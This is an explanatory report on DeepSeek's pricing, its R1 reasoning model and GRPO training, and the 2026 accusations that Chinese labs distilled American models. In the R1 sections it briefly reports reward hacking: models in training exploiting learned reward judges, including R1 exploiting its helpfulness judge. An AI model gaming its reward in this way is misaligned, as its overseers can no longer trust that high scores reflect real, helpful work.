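DeepSeek charged about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens for V2, roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said this covered costs and left a small profit. Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level model five days later, and ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that ByteDance cut its price by 99 percent and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days.

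Liang had not expected this, because he believed the large companies had much higher costs than his and would be selling at a loss. The price war hurt smaller companies that sold access to their own models, but application companies could buy the same service for much less. DeepSeek had gained a reputation more than a lasting price advantage. It was still cutting prices two years later, when it made its V4-Pro model 75 percent cheaper.

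### Others build on DeepSeek's work

Liang's interviewer asked whether others would quickly copy MLA, and they did. Andrew Carr, who had worked at OpenAI, applied the training setup from the V2 paper to his own models. DeepSeek kept MLA in V3, the base for its reasoning model R1. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, used MLA and a similar arrangement of small experts in Kimi K2 in July 2025, and the French company Mistral did the same in Mistral Large 3 that December. *AMLA* (2025) adapted MLA to Huawei's Ascend 910 chip. MLA suits such chips because it does more calculation but moves less data to and from memory.

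American companies went further and used the finished models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported on American businesses' use of Chinese models. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the three companies' answers. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) provides a fourth example, the law-software company Harvey.

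| American company | Chinese model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | The base of Composer 2, its flagship programming model |
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and summaries of 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various; replacing one of the models could take six months |
| Harvey | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The base of Tenet, its first in-house model |

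Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, a developer noticed Kimi's name in Cursor's technical logs within a day. Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, a further-trained version of K2, so it also inherited DeepSeek's design and, through it, Google's Transformer.

The committees found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier, and because no American developer offered open weights that matched them on price and performance. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, likewise said it was switching to save money. The committees also argued that much of China's apparent progress came from the outputs of American models. Cursor told them it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical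 risk".

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), because anyone may download the models' weights and run them on their own servers. Wang writes that Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5 required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

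## Reproducing OpenAI's reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek put a similar model online ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched the full version of o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, and published an account of the training. Readers can use that account to distinguish between what DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI and what it had to discover itself.

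### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained the approach in general terms. o1 writes a chain of thought before it answers, a long stretch of working in which it can check steps and start again. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's standard model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent.

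The announcement included a few full chains of thought as examples but did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how OpenAI rewarded attempts. Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons, including "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that to mean preventing rivals from training on the reasoning. On launch day, Jason Wei of OpenAI wrote, "Obviously I cannot spill the secret" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

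### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that uses the memory-saving attention and small experts of the earlier V2. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. The model received a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not show the model worked solutions at this stage or grade its intermediate steps. It also avoided using a second neural network to score the answers, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

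Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Performance jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

### Comparing attempts with one another

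Reinforcement learning requires judging whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This second model is typically about as large as the main model, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Its predictions are also unreliable when the main model may correct its mistakes later in a long answer.

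DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model. It compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose the model tries a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If the model gets an easier question right 12 times out of 16, each right answer has an advantage of only about +0.58, so a right answer to the harder question counts three times as much.

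If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of GRPO, filters out questions where the attempts are all right or all wrong.

The algorithm also limits how much the model changes. Let ρᵢ be the probability that the updated model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. Training maximizes the average over the group of

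min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further gain in the objective. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

GRPO saved money more than it improved results. In DeepSeek's own comparison on math problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

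### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, was hard to read and did poorly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek turned the method into a usable product in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought, which R1-Zero had produced and people and another model had edited.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
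3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, and used them for training together with 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the learned judge of helpfulness only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit it.

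The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, only two points more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero scored 24.7. R1-Zero had already learned most of the mathematics, and the later training stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use.

DeepSeek put the cost of all this at $294,000, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. The R1-Zero run cost $202,000 of that and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for a little over eight days. The total excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model and the cost of the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million. Even so, a company that already had a strong language model could add reasoning for a small fraction of what the model had cost.

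Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is a "speculative guesstimate" that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. DeepSeek's base model alone took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters (37 billion) and D is the number of training tokens. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the base models, and is not evidence that DeepSeek's reasoning training was ten times as efficient as OpenAI's.

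### How close R1 came

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. Because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the two models may have been tested under different conditions.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 80% | 75% |
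| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

The 2025 AIME is the fairest mathematics test because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1. The gap there is less than one problem out of 15. R1 was furthest behind on factual questions, a weakness that came from its base model. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 24.9 percent on SimpleQA, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o.

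### How quickly the others followed

Several other developers released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview.

| Developer | Model | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
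| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

This was much faster than the spread of GPT-3. Even DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3, and Meta took 23 months to reproduce it. Matching GPT-3 required training an enormous model from scratch, but by late 2024 all of these companies had strong language models they could start from.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of how long the work took. Epoch AI's article reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though it was the last of the five to release a model. If the claim is true, Anthropic spent most of its 24 weeks on something other than discovering the method.

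Counting from OpenAI's announcement also makes the followers look faster than they were. A comment in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), a LessWrong forum discussion, dates OpenAI's breakthrough to the summer of 2023, based on press reports about a secret project called Q*. By that reckoning, DeepSeek's preview model came almost a year and a half after OpenAI's first success.

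### How much DeepSeek copied

OpenAI probably helped its rivals most by showing that the approach worked. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that researchers had published several papers on this kind of training over the previous year, and that rumors about OpenAI's work had circulated for about as long. None of the five rivals had released a reasoning model in that time. Epoch AI calls the rush that follows a breakthrough a "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's record run, which others soon matched. However, some of the five may have been close to releasing their own models, so the timing does not show how much o1 sped them up.

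DeepSeek already had an important part of the method. It introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. That model's answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, and DeepSeek scored them with a trained reward model. R1-Zero's answers could be 32 times as long, and later 64 times, and DeepSeek used a fixed rule to check whether they were right. OpenAI's report that accuracy kept rising with more training and more thinking was a good reason to try GRPO on that scale.

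The announcement still left other labs a lot to find out. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and to grade. It also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. Reinforcement learning failed to improve two smaller base models on the AIME. OpenAI had not warned its rivals about these problems. Its algorithm also remained secret, so outsiders could not tell whether R1's method was the same as o1's.

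OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying more directly. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had proof that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

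To test whether the method needed o1's output, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary version. The method can therefore teach some reasoning to a model that has never seen o1's output, but the score was far below R1's 79.8 percent. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the *Nature* reviewers, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but he told *Scientific American* that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested it would work well without them.

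### The reconstruction of AlphaFold 2

Epoch AI compares reasoning models with an earlier case from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but it described the design only in outline. A small team of academics knew that the system used attention and roughly how its parts fitted together, but not the detailed architecture or the training techniques. The team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, and published it about seven months later, the same day DeepMind's full paper appeared.

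RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ operations compared with 3 × 10²¹. So a group with far less money than DeepMind achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy by working from an outline. R1 came closer to its target in less time, but DeepSeek was a well-equipped company that had already been working on reinforcement learning, the main technique. As Cohen and Levinthal would expect, a hint from OpenAI was much more useful to DeepSeek than to a company with no good base model and no experience of reinforcement learning.

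### "From 1 to 100"

R1 is a strong example for those who think followers can do original work. DeepSeek invented GRPO, found a recipe that OpenAI had not published, and showed that rewards for correct answers could produce long, self-correcting reasoning. R1 passed o1's September score on the 2024 AIME about four months after OpenAI published that score, while people usually put Chinese laboratories six months to a year behind. *Entrepreneur* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek with adding its own ideas to others' work.

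In an interview with the Chinese newspaper *Liberation Daily*, translated in CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo described R1 as development "from 1 to 100" at an unprecedented speed, rather than an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1". He thought that this might matter more than a breakthrough.

Poo's examples of real breakthroughs were the Transformer and backpropagation, the basic method for training neural networks. By that standard o1 might not qualify either, since reinforcement learning and chains of thought both existed before it. But OpenAI was the first to show that combining them on a large scale worked. That was largely settled by the time DeepSeek began its work on R1, and DeepSeek originated a new method within OpenAI's approach.

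### What happened to OpenAI's lead

Each time DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's reasoning models, OpenAI had already announced a better one. In November 2024, R1-Lite-Preview was about as good at mathematics as o1-preview, which had solved 45 percent of the 2024 AIME. OpenAI had reported 74 percent for the full o1 on the day it launched the preview. R1 later matched o1, but OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1's release, so R1 was never at the frontier. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini eleven days after R1, and the full o3 in April 2025.

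R1 changed how OpenAI saw its position. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* quotes Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI would make better models but "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years. R1 displayed its whole chain of thought, and Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) reports that this pushed OpenAI toward showing more of its models' reasoning. Altman also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In August 2025 the company released two open-weight reasoning models.

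The leading American laboratories publish little about their training, so it is harder to know which of DeepSeek's techniques they adopted. They could read the paper, and Epoch AI notes that companies with a lot of compute can copy those with less, especially when the smaller company publishes its models. The influence on academic research is clear. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO was still a standard baseline in October 2026. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, presents a variant that scores 6 points higher than GRPO across five mathematics tests.

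## Training on a rival's outputs

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, the first of many such accusations. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of basing their AI development on the outputs of American models. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models. It can give a follower some of a leader's abilities quickly and cheaply, but people disagree about how much it has helped the Chinese companies and whether a company that learns this way can ever overtake the leader.

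### Matching a teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in 2015. They wanted to transfer what a large neural network had learned to a small one that was cheaper to run. Researchers call the large network the teacher and the small one the student.

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A teacher model given the text "The capital of Australia is" might assign about 90 percent to Canberra, 8 percent to Sydney and 2 percent to Melbourne. An ordinary training text would show only "Canberra" as the next word. A student model trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, and that both are much more likely than "banana".

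Let pᵢ be the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ the student's. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the student gives the three cities 60, 30 and 10 percent, the loss is 0.60. The lowest possible loss is 0.38, which the student reaches only when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton and his colleagues also used a setting called temperature, T. If zᵢ is the raw score a network gives word i, then

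pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1 these are the usual probabilities. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities become 69, 21 and 10 percent, so the student learns more from the less likely words.

### Training on a teacher's text

A rival usually can't train on a model's full word probabilities, because commercial services return only the text the model wrote and, at most, the probability of each word it chose, according to the software company MindStudio. The rival can still collect the text and train on it like any other text. Kim and Rush described a method of this kind in 2016, and most people now mean this kind of training when they say "distillation". Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name.

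For each word, the student's loss is now −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word the teacher wrote. Averaged over enough of the teacher's answers, this equals the loss above with T = 1, so the student has the same target as before. It needs to see more of the teacher's answers to reach that target, since the teacher in the example would write "Melbourne" only once in 50 tries.

This still saves the follower work and money. The leader had to learn how to solve hard problems by trial and error, and its model's answers contain the results. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, the model generated about 5.3 million attempts, each scored only at the end. A student model trained on worked solutions gets a target for every word. The follower also pays per answer, whereas a large cluster of chips is a big financial commitment. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

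But the follower does not get the teacher's weights, its design or the procedure that trained it. Leading companies also hide most of their models' reasoning, and an answer without the reasoning is much less useful for training. The data cover only the questions the follower thought to ask. The follower also has to work out how to use the answers, which Lambert considers a research problem in itself, since text from a good teacher sometimes makes the student worse.

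### What students learned from ChatGPT and R1

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT this way mostly failed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the imitators' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitators barely improved on tests of knowledge and skill that the training text did not cover well. The raters had not noticed that the imitators picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. A better base model helped more than additional ChatGPT text.

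That study describes the models of early 2023. Two years later, DeepSeek had stronger base models, far more text, and a teacher model whose outputs included its reasoning. It trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected for training R1. Epoch AI gives the scores for four of the resulting Qwen models.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
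|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to o1's original 74 percent on the same AIME. This was a real transfer of ability, unlike the imitation of ChatGPT's style. How much ability transferred depended heavily on the student's size. The smallest model still did well on MATH, an easier test, but it solved less than half as many AIME problems as the largest. On GPQA, it scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

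R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 20 times as many as its largest student. The two look nearly the same size in the column of active parameters because that column counts only the parameters used for each token.

For small models, distillation also seems to work better than reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 55.5 percent. The distilled model started from a newer version of Qwen, which must account for some of the difference.

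### How much compute it saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute a follower saves. The Qwen students had needed several times less compute for their original training than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. These estimates differ so much that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

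The evidence from wider sets of tests is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from its large ones and probably have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. The savings in these examples are in tokens and parameters, and it is not obvious how either translates into compute.

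Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation cuts compute needs several-fold but probably not tenfold, which was roughly the disadvantage many Chinese developers faced. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, while DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion.

### Why students still need reinforcement learning

A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an error in one step out of a hundred, it will finish a hundred-step programming task without an error only 37 percent of the time. After an error, it is in a situation the teacher rarely gets into, so the teacher's solutions contain few examples of what to do. In reinforcement learning, the student often gets into such situations and earns a reward when it recovers.

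Reinforcement learning algorithms are also designed to train a model on its own attempts. GRPO, for example, needs the probability the model gave each attempt when it wrote it. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and Lambert points out that a developer cannot substitute text from another company's model, so it has to pay for this stage itself.

Lambert returned to the subject in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. He argues that distillation helps mainly early in post-training, when a developer trains a model on perhaps a million questions with good answers. It helps most when the developer is entering a new field, and his example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. After distillation, the developer still has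 to generate and filter more data and then do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Distillation's share of a model's final performance has shrunk as reinforcement learning's share has grown.

Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers at two fully open projects, Olmo and OpenThoughts, had trouble improving their recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes got the best results from an unexpected smaller model. He gives no measurements of how much distillation adds, so his review rests on his judgment as an experienced developer.

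### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning; harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
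| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks; programming; data analysis; computer use; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming in long tasks; tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence and had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic argued that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models and did not prove that restrictions on chip exports had failed.

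OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by mostly China-based organizations. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he argued that companies which built their AI on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in it. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the measures Kratsios proposed, mainly sharing information and coordinating defenses, would help somewhat but would not stop the practice.

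Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, to make it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻). That date favoured his argument, since Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in early June, but the earlier release still gave Moonshot six weeks at most. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably had no effect on K3, and other researchers told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that evidence was lacking.

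The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's quoted cost of $5.6 million for training its V3 model was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the sharpest line in the document because the low figure had made DeepSeek famous.

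Two days later Anthropic made a different kind of accusation in a 154-page report, described in a Taiwanese news article, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Anthropic alleged that over ten days Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It accused DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users. If this is true, some of the answers that impressed Kimi's customers came from Claude. It would not affect tests that outsiders run on Kimi's published weights.

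### The Chinese replies

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a request for comment made outside office hours. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, China's internet regulator began investigating both companies because they might have exposed Chinese users' data to an American company.

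After the accusation about K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the Americans had no evidence and were applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also mentioned how soon Chinese models came out after American ones, apparently to suggest that there had been no time to copy. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, includes a comment that the ministry was denying the practice while arguing that everybody did it.

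The ministry responded similarly to the September advisory. It called distillation "a common practice", accused the United States of wanting a monopoly on AI, and threatened countermeasures, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

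### Was distillation the core of their work?

Some of these companies almost certainly trained on American models' outputs. Anthropic could see the requests, and a general statement that everyone distills is a weak denial. The evidence on how much those outputs contributed to their models is much weaker.

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work. Their discussion of the individual companies lists the American models each one had used and the skills it was after, but doesn't estimate how much any Chinese model had improved. The section on DeepSeek includes Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models whose outputs were used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 and seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but those updates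 can't explain R1's original success.

Lambert estimated the scale from Anthropic's February figures. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. He thought this could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens. He wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team that most of the company didn't know about.

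That may be too dismissive. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that are enough to distill R1. But those 4 billion tokens were carefully chosen solutions, whereas DeepSeek used some of its exchanges with Claude for grading and rewriting politically sensitive answers. Anthropic may also have detected only some of the exchanges.

Lambert did not think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. He noted that their published research showed excellent systems for reinforcement learning, which they could not have obtained by asking Claude questions. Nor could they have obtained the designs that DeepSeek introduced and others copied that way. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and Lambert builds open models with the help of other models' outputs.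 Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, particularly in programming and long tasks, where Claude was strongest, but the stronger claim that it was the core of their strategy remains unproven.

### American companies learn from Chinese models

The Commerce Ministry was right that the borrowing goes both ways. Thinking Machines Lab, run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, the day before K3 appeared. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

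Inkling also resembles DeepSeek's models in its design. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, and two shared experts process all tokens, the arrangement DeepSeek described in 2024.

An American company that distills Kimi is in a different legal position from a Chinese company that distills Claude, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude. DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow others to distill it. Open weights also allow better distillation. Anyone who runs an open model can see the probability it gives every possible next token and use Hinton's original method, so an American company can learn more from each of Kimi's answers than a Chinese company can from each of Claude's.

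It's becoming hard to trace a model's abilities to one developer. The American agencies allege that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o. If so, Inkling learned partly from GPT-4o, through Kimi K2.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student must therefore stay behind if it learns from only one teacher, imitates all of that teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, and gets no other training. Developers seldom train models this way.

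A developer training on a rival's outputs can throw away the bad answers. Suppose the teacher model solves a certain kind of problem 60 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent. If the developer requests four solutions to each problem and checks them, it will get at least one correct solution to about 97 percent of the problems. A student model trained only on the correct solutions learns from better work than the teacher normally produces. DeepSeek filtered R1's training examples in a similar way. The method requires answers that can be checked, so it suits mathematics and programming better than essays.

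A developer can also train a student model on the outputs of several teacher models. If three teachers are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority answer is right about 90 percent of the time. Models often share mistakes, which reduces the gain, but a student can still learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another. The agencies listed 18 models from four American companies as sources for Moonshot.

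Above all, developers can keep training a model after distillation. Thinking Machines began Inkling's later training with text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models, then used most of that stage's compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. By the company's own figures, Inkling beat Kimi K2.5 on 15 of the 18 ability tests given to both models.

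| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 84.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 80.0% |
| MCP Atlas (using tools) | 74.1% | 64.0% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0% | 50.2% | 64.5% |

Inkling also had other teachers and its original training on 45 trillion tokens, so nobody can say how much of its ability came from Kimi. But learning from Kimi did not limit it to Kimi's level.

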